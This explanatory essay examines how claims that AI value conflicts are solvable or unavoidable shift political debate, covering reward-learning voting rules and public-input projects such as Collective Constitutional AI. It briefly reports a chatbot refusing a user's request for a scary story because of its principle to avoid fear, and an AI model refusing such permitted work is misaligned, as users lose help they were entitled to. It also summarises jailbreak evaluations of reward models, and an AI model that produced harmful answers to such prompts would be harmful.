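# Political uses of calling an AI conflict technically solvable or tragically unavoidable

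## What it means to call a value conflict solvable or unavoidable

A value conflict is a situation in which serving one thing people care about appears to harm another. Artificial intelligence (AI) creates many of them. For example, a hospital that pools patient records may get better predictions but weaken privacy, and a company that tests a product for six more months may make it safer but lose customers to a rival. People who argue about such cases often make either a solvability claim, that better engineering or design can remove the conflict, or an unavoidability claim, that no option spares both values. Either claim can be true, but both also have political uses, because someone who accepts one has less reason to keep arguing about the choice and perhaps less reason to blame whoever made it.

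One long-running dispute of this sort concerns accuracy and explanation. Suppose a judge ruling on bail relies on an algorithm's estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The most accurate algorithms may use deep learning, in which a program adjusts very many internal numbers until its predictions fit past data, and even the developers may not fully understand the result. The defendant then has little basis for contesting the estimate. Some people say this problem is unavoidable because accurate models have to be complex, and complex models can't be explained. Others say engineers can solve it by building models that are just as accurate and that people can understand.

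Whittlestone and colleagues (2019) treated the conflict between accuracy and transparency as an open empirical question in *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a Nuffield Foundation report that set out a research agenda for the field. They wrote that the most accurate models tend to be complicated, but that researchers had begun to develop methods that increased transparency without losing accuracy. A court needs to know whether that loss is avoidable. If it isn't, somebody has to decide how much accuracy an explanation is worth. If engineers can remove it, the court can wait for them to do so. It can also use the same claim to justify installing the opaque system now and counting on an explanation later, which is much riskier.

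### Options, feasible sets and the Pareto frontier

To define these terms precisely, suppose a company has three possible designs for an AI assistant, and testers have scored each out of 100 for safety and for usefulness. Engineers later propose a fourth design, S.

| Design | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 90 |
| Q | 80 | 70 |
| R | 70 | 60 |
| S (proposed later) | 82 | 91 |

The feasible set contains the options available when money, time, law, knowledge and other people's behaviour are taken as fixed. At the start it holds P, Q and R. Choosing between Q and R involves no conflict, because Q scores ten points higher on both values and nobody who cares only about these two values has a reason to pick R. Choosing between P and Q does involve a conflict, because moving from P to Q gains 20 points of safety and loses 20 of usefulness. P and Q form the Pareto frontier, the set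 of feasible options that nobody can improve on one value without losing on another, and R lies behind it.

R still matters to the politics of the choice, because a manager who prefers P can present R as "the safe alternative". Choosing R over P gains ten points of safety but loses 30 points of usefulness, or three points for every point gained. Choosing Q over P loses only one point of usefulness for every point of safety gained. The manager has said nothing false about R, but the trade-off now looks three times as steep as it is. A claim about a trade-off therefore needs checking against every feasible option, including those nobody has presented.

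Design S removes the conflict between P and Q. It beats P by 22 points on safety and one on usefulness, and it beats Q by two points on safety and 21 on usefulness, so once S enters the feasible set, it is the only design on the frontier. But S has to be available when the decision is due, and a prototype that needs two more years is outside the feasible set today. S also settles the choice only among these four designs. If someone builds a fifth design that scores 95 for safety and 75 for usefulness, the frontier has two points again, and the company has to choose between 13 more points of safety and 16 more of usefulness.

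The scores also rest on judgements about what counts as safety and whose usefulness to measure. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a predictive healthcare system that improves outcomes overall but worsens them for a minority whose data are scarce. That system would count as an improvement if it were scored by a single average.

### Three kinds of dilemma

Whittlestone and colleagues sort value conflicts by what prevents both values from being served. In a true dilemma, the conflict lies in the values themselves, so no practical solution can avoid it. Their example is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must either bury her dead brother or obey the king who has forbidden it, so fulfilling one duty means breaking the other. They think some AI cases may have this form, such as when a workplace cannot automate a task without devaluing the human skill it used to require. Certain mathematical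 definitions of fairness also conflict in this way.

In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from present constraints, such as the state of technology or the time and money available for finding a solution. The Nuffield Foundation report classifies the conflict between accuracy and transparency this way. Unlike in a true dilemma, those in charge can choose whether to use the technology as it is and accept a trade-off, or hold it back and pay for research that might serve both values. They can also mix the two. The report points out that this choice is itself a value conflict, between benefits now and a better system later.

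A false dilemma is a conflict that someone asserts even though a way out exists. Whittlestone and colleagues use the term broadly, to include cases in which people could commit more time and resources to a solution or postpone a technology they don't have to adopt. This overlaps with their account of a dilemma in practice, where delay and research are also options. It is easier to apply a stricter usage, in which a dilemma is false only if the feasible set includes an option that already serves both values. P against Q is a dilemma in practice while S is only a drawing, but once S is on the market, a company that still says it must choose between P and Q is asserting a false dilemma.

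The three kinds call for different evidence. One working design that serves both values is enough to refute the claim that none can. Showing that a dilemma is true requires an argument that covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so a list of failed attempts is not enough. Showing a dilemma in practice requires only a search of what is available now, and the finding goes out of date. Many claims that a conflict is unavoidable are made without any search. Whittlestone and colleagues mention the company that says privacy has to be sacrificed but has not properly studied other ways to reach its goals. They add that a concrete case may combine all three kinds when the values of the different people involved are considered separately.

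### When every option is bad

If the search for a solution is honest and none exists, the chooser still has to act. Philosophers disagree, at least in emphasis, about what the chooser then owes.

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which converts gains and losses to a common scale and compares the totals, can help answer the obvious question but cannot address the tragic one. Nussbaum argues that it often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one. On this view, a company that computes the better of P and Q cannot conclude from the computation that it has done nothing wrong.

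Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it helps people think about how to design a society in which they face such choices less often. It leads people to ask what produced the chooser's options, and who could have arranged things so that one of them was free of serious wrong. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives an example. Governments had to weigh infections against unemployment, and tracing against privacy, with no time to prevent the dilemma, but some had made such dilemmas more likely by cutting healthcare budgets earlier. A minister could truthfully say in 2020 that no good option remained and still share responsibility for that. For Nussbaum, then, calling a choice tragic is a reason to examine the earlier decisions that led to it, not an excuse for them, and people who say "it was tragic" to end the conversation skip that examination.

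*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2011) also proposes changing the situation that produced the dilemma, with technology as a means of doing so. It starts from a definition by the economist Timur Kuran, in which each value sets a threshold that an acceptable option must reach. The options that reach every threshold form the moral opportunity set, and when that set is empty the agent is in moral overload. In the example above, suppose the company will accept nothing below 75 for safety or 80 for usefulness. P fails on safety, Q fails on usefulness and R fails on both, so the set is empty until S becomes available.

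Van den Hoven and colleagues discuss other ways out that Kuran listed for an agent in this position. The agent can lower a threshold. For example, Q would qualify if the minimum usefulness were 70. The agent can also avoid the choice, revise the long-term commitment, or rationalise by arguing that the two values never conflicted, like a traveller who gives up the car for the train and decides that trains are more comfortable anyway. Some of these responses are psychologically helpful but morally poor. Even a justified choice usually leaves a "moral residue", which consists of the unfulfilled duty and regret about it.

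They propose enlarging the set of options through innovation, an approach they say is missing from Kuran's list. Their premise comes from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who held that people have a second-order duty to act so that, if they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both. Here, M(T) means "A and B are jointly feasible with technology T".

1. People ought to do A and ought to do B.
2. With present technology they cannot do both, and M(T) holds for some better technology T.
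3. By Marcus's principle, people ought to bring it about that they can do both.
4. So people ought to look for T.

Their most everyday example is a parent who has promised to attend a neighbour's party but must also watch a baby, and no sitter is free. This was a dilemma in ancient Greece that a baby monitor now resolves.

The argument yields a duty to look for S but no assurance of finding it, and the authors say explicitly that the second-order "ought" does not imply "can". An engineer who cites the argument to promise that S will come is claiming more than it supports. Innovation also helps only with some conflicts. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, a paper on safety rules for research, states that engineering can contribute when the values conflict only in the light of certain technical possibilities, and not as such. Whether a conflict meets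 this condition depends largely on how people define the values. Van den Hoven and colleagues say that "smart" surveillance cameras, which restrict the flow of personal data, let a city have both security and privacy. That is persuasive if privacy means control over who receives the data, but someone who objects to being watched in a public square at all gains very little from such cameras.

They also credit Germany's advanced environmental technology to the Green Party, which openly set the duty to protect the environment against the duty to grow. (They date this to the 1960s, but the party was founded in 1980.) If they are right about the cause, engineers found a way to reconcile the two values because politicians had kept the conflict in public view. If calling a conflict solvable quiets the debate early, it could remove the pressure that would have led to a solution.

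### Hard choices

In both accounts so far, the difficulty comes from the available options. The philosopher Ruth Chang has described a different difficulty, in which the options may be decent but the chooser still cannot rank them. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) summarises her view that two options are on a par when people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. Such options are similar in overall value but very different in kind, and "it may matter very much which you choose". Chang calls the choice between them a hard choice.

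Parity differs from a tie. If P and Q were exactly equal in value, raising Q's safety score from 80 to 81 would make Q the better option. If they are on a par, the extra point may still leave neither option better. More testing does not help either, because no facts are missing. The chooser has to decide which considerations to commit to.

Engineers cannot resolve a hard choice by computation, though they may at some point make it unnecessary by building S. The chooser also cannot say that there was no alternative, because they picked one of two eligible options.

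Chang developed the idea for a single person or authority. Dobbe and colleagues extend it to the many parties an AI system affects, who differ in interests and power. They argue that weighing options becomes political in such a group, and that mathematical formalism alone cannot settle what counts as safe. They also distinguish two conditions that developers tend to confuse. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, so more data may help. Under normative indeterminacy, no standard or consensus exists yet, and people have to make one. A developer who mistakes indeterminacy for uncertainty will keep collecting preferences to find a standard that does not yet exist.

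Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, reach a similar conclusion from their work on engineering education. They regard many questions, such as how self-driving cars should behave, as ones that a society decides together through its institutions. An engineer who settles such a question by private conscience, however carefully, is making a decision that belongs to other people.

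### Whether a claim is true and what people do with it

The truth of a claim and its political use are separate matters. A company may say without any study that privacy has to go and turn out, by luck, to be right. A researcher may promise a fix in good faith and be wrong. In neither case does the truth of the claim tell us what the speaker gained by making it. (A third statement, that a technology will arrive whatever anyone does, is a forecast about events and makes no claim about whether two values can both be served.)

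People who accept either claim tend to change their minds about who should decide. If engineers can fix the conflict, it looks like a job for engineers. If nothing can fix it, there may seem to be no decision left, and whoever runs the system carries on. Political scientists call this depoliticisation, which means taking a contested choice out of public argument and leaving it to experts, firms or procedures. It can be reasonable, since few people need a public debate about whether to prefer S to P once S is available with no added drawbacks. The case for it is weaker while S is only a promise, and weakest for a true dilemma. For true dilemmas, Whittlestone and colleagues want public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through the controversy, and they warn against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. They want the same deliberation for a dilemma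 in practice that people must act on now.

The claims also change who has to prove what. Suppose the company ships P and a regulator would rather have Q. If the company says that S will be ready next year, the regulator must justify giving up 20 points of usefulness to fix a problem that will supposedly soon disappear, and no one examines the company's schedule. If the company says that nothing safer would be useful enough to sell, the regulator must produce a counterexample, probably without the test results that only the company holds. Either way, the burden of proof falls on the regulator, which has less information. Legal tests of necessity can shift that burden back to the party that wants to impose the loss.

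Either claim can also reduce blame for harm. Calling a conflict solvable makes the harm look like a defect that the system's makers are fixing, while calling it unavoidable makes the harm look like a necessary part of a trade-off. But a solvability claim can just as easily increase blame, since a company that could have shipped S has a poor excuse for shipping P, and campaigners often make the claim for exactly that reason. An unavoidability claim can likewise open an argument that others would prefer to close. A citizen who says that no neutral technical answer exists may be asking for a vote. Interpreting either claim therefore requires looking at who makes it, at what stage of the decision, and what that person wants the listener to stop asking.

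## How an engineering formulation takes a value choice out of public view

Before engineers can remove a value conflict, someone has to turn it into a specification, a description of what the system should do that is exact enough to build and test. Writing one can settle several disputes that nobody outside the team ever hears about. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company builds an AI assistant to help American high-school students apply to college, and trains it on customer feedback. The feedback includes whether customers want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better answers, but poorer students lose advice they need to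 work out how to pay for college.

### From dispute to specification

People could reasonably disagree about whether this assistant should give students the answers they like or get as many of them as possible into a college they can afford. Suppose the company chooses approval as its target, because a customer can pick the better of two answers in seconds and enrolment takes years to measure. A school counsellor could object that students may like an answer that loses them a grant. But the counsellor probably never hears about the decision, which the company describes in its documents as the choice of a metric.

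The company also decides whose judgements count. It asks its customers, so students who can't pay for the assistant have no say. Dobbe and colleagues describe a tension at this stage between inclusion and resolution. A developer has to involve enough people for the result to be legitimate, but still arrive at requirements a team can build.

Developers next decide what information the system will have about the people who answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's inputs, here family income. Without it, the system can't learn that richer and poorer students want different things, and it has to produce one ranking for everybody. But some students would object to telling a chatbot what their parents earn. Dobbe and colleagues treat the choice of inputs as a hard choice because leaving a feature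 out can remove a question from deliberation, while including it can shut out some forms of dissent.

Then the company weights the answers, usually by counting each one once. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of users might be high-income. Suppose that hearing about the grant harms each high-income student by one unit and benefits each low-income student by 50. Among 100 students, the information does 1,000 units of good and 80 units of harm, but loses the vote by 80 to 20. No one at the company has argued that a wasted minute matters as much as a lost education, so low-income students have no argument to dispute.

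The company also needs a threshold for release, such as users preferring the new version's answers to the old ones in at least 55% of comparisons. A version that drops the Pell Grant would pass easily. It would fail under a rule that no income group may end up worse off, but the company can't apply that rule without the income data it chose not to collect. A regulator or consumer group could press for the stricter rule if it knew a threshold existed. Dobbe and colleagues cite Wallach and Marchant's argument that new institutions will have to work out what performance is acceptable. Until such institutions exist, whoever ships the product tends to make that decision.

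Engineers then optimise the assistant, which means training it to score as well as possible, and they choose how strongly to do so. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on this kind of training, that strong optimisation can turn a small gap between two answers' scores into a large difference in how often users see them. Few people outside the team would know what this setting does, so few could object to it.

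Finally, the company can truthfully report that 80% of users prefer the new assistant, and it may add that the assistant reflects what students want. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* criticises this sort of claim, which presents the output of many layers of processing as people's own true wishes. Dobbe and colleagues separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks how it behaves in its actual setting. The 80% figure bears only on verification. A journalist who wants to challenge the figure will probably check whether it is accurate, and it is. By then the discussion no longer includes the choice of target, raters and weights, even though nobody set out to hide it.

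### One hundred raters and three answers

Counting each judgement once doesn't settle how to combine the judgements when there are more than two answers. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers, with 60 ranking them A, B, C and 40 ranking them B, C, A. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. A gets 120 points (60 × 2), B gets 140 (60 × 1 + 40 × 2) and C gets 40 (40 × 1), so B wins. If an engineer removes C from the list, A wins, because 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and C would have lost under any sensible rule, since every rater prefers B to C.

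Either result is defensible. A is the favourite of a clear majority, but 40 people put it last, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda rewards broad acceptability over majority support, and that its critics think it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Choosing between A and B means deciding how far a majority should give way to a minority that strongly dislikes its favourite. This is an old political question, and engineers who train a chatbot may answer it without realising.

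They usually do so through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual prediction formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

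P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This formula suits raters who share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes. When they really disagree, there may be no scores that fit all their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the best-fitting scores then rank the answers by Borda count. The key step is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to the wins that raters actually gave it. Answers with more wins in total therefore get higher scores, and the total number of wins is the Borda count. (A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, which makes 120.)

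For the 100 raters, the best-fitting scores are 0.305 for B, 0 for A and −1.241 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the contested comparison between A and B backwards. Its predictions for A still add up to 120, and those for B to 140, but only because it understates A's support against B and overstates it against C. Training the chatbot to score highly on this model then enlarges the error. Suppose the chatbot gave A and B equally often before this training. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(0.305β), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. Users then see B about 1.4 times as often as A if β is 1, and about 21 times as often if β is 10, although 60 raters out of 100 preferred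 A.

Since C decides the outcome, how it got onto the list matters. Both groups of raters place C directly after B, as they would if it were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Language models produce such near-copies very easily. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, so the scores can depend on how many versions of an answer the developers happened to sample. Procaccia and colleagues also propose a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others. It works, but someone has to define when two answers count as close.

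A decision about data cleaning can reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and discard the rest as noise. Reward learning then follows Copeland's voting rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C, so A comes first. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement among raters can reflect ambiguity or differing values rather than error, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Members of such a group would have good reason to object to this step, but they would first need to find it in a data-processing script.

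Later research has added more rules, which give different results from the same 100 rankings. Nash learning from human feedback skips the scores and searches for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average in the raters' comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a chatbot's behaviour proportional to the views in the population.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard reward learning (Borda) | B scores highest |
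| Majority choice on each pair first (Copeland) | A scores highest |
| Nash learning, with no other constraint | A every time |
| Strict proportionality | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every such training objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule, so none is neutral between values. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes that developers choose the rule openly and adjust it, instead of getting one as a by-product of the mathematics, as they do now.

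The Borda result describes an idealised procedure with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, whereas a real reward model uses the same internal numbers to score all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Ge and colleagues showing that a simple model of this kind can score C above B even when every rater prefers B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable finding by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF does respect majorities if each comparison comes from a single rater. This finding is less reassuring if the majority on each pair is only one person. These qualifications make it harder to know which rule a particular chatbot follows, and therefore harder to object to that rule.

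The raters could object by lying about their rankings. If the 60 who prefer A rank the answers A, C, B, then A keeps its 120 points and wins, while C rises to 100 and B falls to 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda gives raters an incentive to do this. The 60 would have to understand the rule and have a fair idea of how the others will rank the answers, which is plausible for an organised group but not for workers labelling answers alone.

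None of these rules accounts for how strongly anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure that uses only comparisons can always identify which answer does the most good on average, so no amount of extra data of the same type would solve the Pell Grant problem. But this limit comes from the questions the company chose to ask. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each rater for two comparisons can be enough, under some conditions, to reveal how preferences vary across the population, and the time raters take to answer can indicate how strongly they feel.

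### Making a political problem technical

The anthropologist James Ferguson described something similar in foreign aid in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), a study of the Thaba-Tseka development project in Lesotho, a small country inside South Africa. The project's planners saw overgrazed pastures and farmers who would not sell their cattle even in a drought. They blamed traditional values, and their remedy was markets, imported breeds and private pasture. When the project fenced in common land, villagers tore down the fence. Ferguson argued that the men of Lesotho worked in South African mines, where jobs were dangerous and irregular, and bought cattle as savings for retirement, so selling when drought had driven prices down made no sense to them. The planners had left the mines and apartheid out of their description of Lesotho because a livestock project could do nothing about either.

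Ferguson was more interested in the project's side effects than in its failure. The project strengthened the government's presence in a district that had resisted it, and decisions about who could use the land came to look like livestock management. In a passage reproduced in *Thought Provokers*, he describes the development apparatus as "depoliticizing everything it touches, everywhere whisking political realities out of sight". The editors of *Humanity*, who interviewed him in 2013, summarised his thesis as saying that the latent function of development is to extend state bureaucracy, and that this explains why the work continues despite its failures. This is a strong claim, because an effect can suit somebody without being the reason a practice continues. The weaker claim, that a technical description can have political effects its writers never intended, is easier to defend and is enough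 for the Pell Grant case.

In *Development*, a summary of her research on Indonesia, the anthropologist Tania Li uses "rendering technical" for the way experts define a problem and draw its boundaries so that a technical solution will fit. She finds this in programmes from the colonial period to the present. Experts on poverty reduction observe that poor people lack education and assets or live in remote places, but leave out the social relations that cause these conditions. Too often, she writes, the conclusion is that the poor are responsible for their own fate.

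Dobbe and colleagues cite Li and apply the point to engineering. Engineers traditionally draw a mathematical boundary, called a "control volume", around the part of the world they are analysing, which lets them ignore a problem's history and politics. For the college assistant, the boundary contains answers and customers' choices between them. The price of college and the students who can't afford the assistant are outside it, so an engineer can improve everything inside without affecting either.

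The boundary also limits what people can say. A rater choosing between A and B cannot say that the company should not build the assistant. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish learning people's preferences from refusal, the rejection of the specification altogether, and argue that developers need channels for dissent as well as for preferences. If dissent persists and no consensus emerges, they want developers to still have the option of not designing the system. San Francisco residents used refusal in 2022, when their protests stopped the deployment of armed police robots.

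Some scholars extend the critique to AI alignment as a whole, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter describing an out-of-control race between AI laboratories. An accompanying policy brief recommended more public money for technical alignment research. Critics who draw on Marx's political economy reply that particular governments and companies control AI development, and that talk of humanity losing control hides who they are. They see alignment as mainly a question of who decides, and argue that the badly paid workers who label the training data should have a say.

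The critics are right that the pace and purpose of AI development depend on decisions by identifiable people, but the technical problem is also real. A company can choose how fast to train a system and still fail to predict what the system will do. Its engineers would face the same difficulty if the company were under democratic control.

### When a formula exposes the choice

The real alternative to a specification is often an official's discretion, which can be much harder to challenge. Critics tend to compare the specification with an open public argument instead. Suppose a hospital committee promises to balance urgency against benefit when it allocates organs. It hasn't said how many extra years of life would justify passing over someone who has waited longer, and two similar patients may get different answers without either finding out. A formula requires a number, so an official who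 had avoided the trade-off now has to defend a position on it. A patient can ask for the number, a statistician can calculate who loses by it, and an opponent can propose a different one.

The example of the 100 raters supports this reply, because nobody could have shown that C decides between A and B if the rule had been "use good judgement". Halpern and colleagues say that the language of voting theory makes the assumptions in a training method more transparent and lets people compare them. Siththaranjan and colleagues found the Borda result by working out what the usual formula implies, and anyone who knows the mathematics can check their proof.

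The researchers also used a formal method to find a conflict that the usual training had hidden. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the standard each rater applied. The researchers compared reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, and the combined model did so for 25.1%. Training on the combined data had therefore produced a compromise between the two values that nobody had chosen.

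Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters disagree. In one version, the answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined, a sign that the inputs were missing something. In another version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard method. These figures come from reward models rather than finished chatbots. The gain depends on this cautious scoring rule, which someone had to choose. Without it, the same version's jailbreak figure was 32.1%, worse than the standard method's. But the method does show developers where people disagree, so they can no longer claim to be unaware of the disagreement.

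The best example supporting the reply is the formula for allocating kidneys to transplant patients across the US, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses his account to show how a public can form around an algorithm. The weights on factors such as age and medical history could determine who lived and who died. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to share it with patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. Reaching a compromise took a decade, far longer than anyone had expected, and not everyone was happy with it. Robinson quotes one description of the outcome, that the ideals were irreconcilable and "we make some sort of sausage". The formula gave people something definite to argue about, though it didn't remove the conflict. Robinson doesn't present the case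 as typical, and warns that a shift to algorithms all too often weakens democratic control.

The kidney formula was easier to contest than a reward model, partly because its weights referred to things patients could understand, such as age. A reward model's scores come from very many internal numbers that have no such meaning. The people the kidney formula affected also knew that it affected them. The Knight essay borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that a public forms when people recognise a shared problem and act on it. Patients on a waiting list can do that, but a student whose assistant never mentions the Pell Grant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Publishing the training formula would therefore do little for that student unless someone else studied its effects and explained them.

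Timing and power also matter. The kidney debate took place while the formula was still a proposal, and people without technical training had enough influence to change it. In discussing how a system enters use, Dobbe and colleagues similarly ask whether people can leave it without risk and whether they have a regular way to get their concerns considered. A company can publish every weight without offering either, in which case its critics will know exactly what they object to but have no way to change it.

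Even a formula that meets all these conditions reveals only the choices it covers. The kidney formula divided the available organs. Patients could argue for years about how much weight to give age, and the formula would not show them whether the country should do more to increase donation or prevent kidney disease.

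## Whether public input built into AI systems restores the argument

Some AI developers, accused of deciding for everyone, have responded by collecting public views and building them into their systems. This could bring a value choice back into public argument if participants could debate the actual conflict and their conclusion limited what the developer could do. The main exercises so far have only partly met these conditions.

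### What developers asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot on a written list of principles. A grading model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices, so changing the list should change how the chatbot answers.

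A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam and confused answers. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people already interested in AI. The researchers assumed it would add little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but plenty of people have heard of a product without discussing it in the past month.

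Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 of the statements remained after moderation. The researchers kept those with the broadest support, merged duplicates and reworded the resulting statements for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This gave them 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appeared in the list that Anthropic's employees had written for Claude, the company's chatbot. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

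The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The two scored almost the same in mathematics and language. The model trained on the public's list showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, a difference that Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls clear but small. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, this model set out the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to give a view. Public input therefore changed behaviour, but only in small research models. The Claude that customers used at the time was based on the employees' list.

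OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US and all able to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec and adopted some of the proposals after an internal review.

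The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, as seems likely, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that the model applying it had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, instead looks for common ground within a group. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* describes how it works. Participants each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how far each participant will agree with them. Participants rank the drafts and comment on the winner, and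 the system produces revised drafts for a final ranking.

The researchers tried this with 5,734 people in the UK and again in an online citizens' assembly. Wichers reports in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people, and that their views moved closer together. The system has remained an experiment. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) report in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that its designers say they don't intend to use it publicly.

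### What agreement leaves out

Value conflicts arise where people disagree, but each exercise looked for what they share. The effect of looking for agreement is easiest to see in the rule that Huang and colleagues used to choose statements. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares to get a score. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

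Suppose that one group has 800 members and the other has 200.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Avoid slang | 98% | 60% | 90% | 0.59 |
| Put individual liberty first | 80% | 25% | 69% | 0.20 |
| Put the common good first | 20% | 70% | 30% | 0.14 |

Only the first statement passes. The second has more support overall but fails because many people in the smaller group don't share it, which is a reasonable way to stop a majority from imposing its taste on a minority. The last two are opposite sides of a value conflict, and both fail. Huang and colleagues put two very similar statements to the vote, and neither made the list. But the conflict still arises when a user with flu asks a chatbot for help planning a crowded party, and the public's list doesn't settle which answer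 the chatbot will give.

Principles approved separately can also conflict. Under the public's list, the chatbot should be as helpful as possible, be creative and choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this list refused, while the model trained on the employees' list wrote the story. Participants had approved the principles one at a time, and nobody had asked whether avoiding fear should outweigh giving users what they want. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

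Engineers settled at least one of the trade-offs themselves. Anthropic reports that early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for harmful earlier answers. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. That was sensible, but it also set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without any vote by the participants.

Huang and colleagues' suggestion that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides seems premature. They found little polarisation in the votes, but many of the statements resembled "The AI should tell the truth", which few people would oppose. They also note that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. Nelson, in *What Do We Want From AI?*, makes the same point about fairness, which everyone supports in the abstract while disagreeing vehemently about affirmative action.

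The Habermas Machine was designed to produce agreement. Wichers objects that its designers then treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so assumed that democracy should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the process cannot end with a finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. A group divided over the voting age might all endorse a statement that young people's views matter and that any reform should follow careful study, and still not know whether 16-year-olds should vote.

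Legislatures act by majority vote all the time, and the losing side keeps its position and can try again. This is a problem for the designers if they reply that people need some agreement before they can act together. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra also points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents, so its results can't show whether people changed their minds or the wording was just well chosen. Participants also tended to see the AI's statements as more neutral than a human mediator's, and Sætra worries that this could make them less critical of the content.

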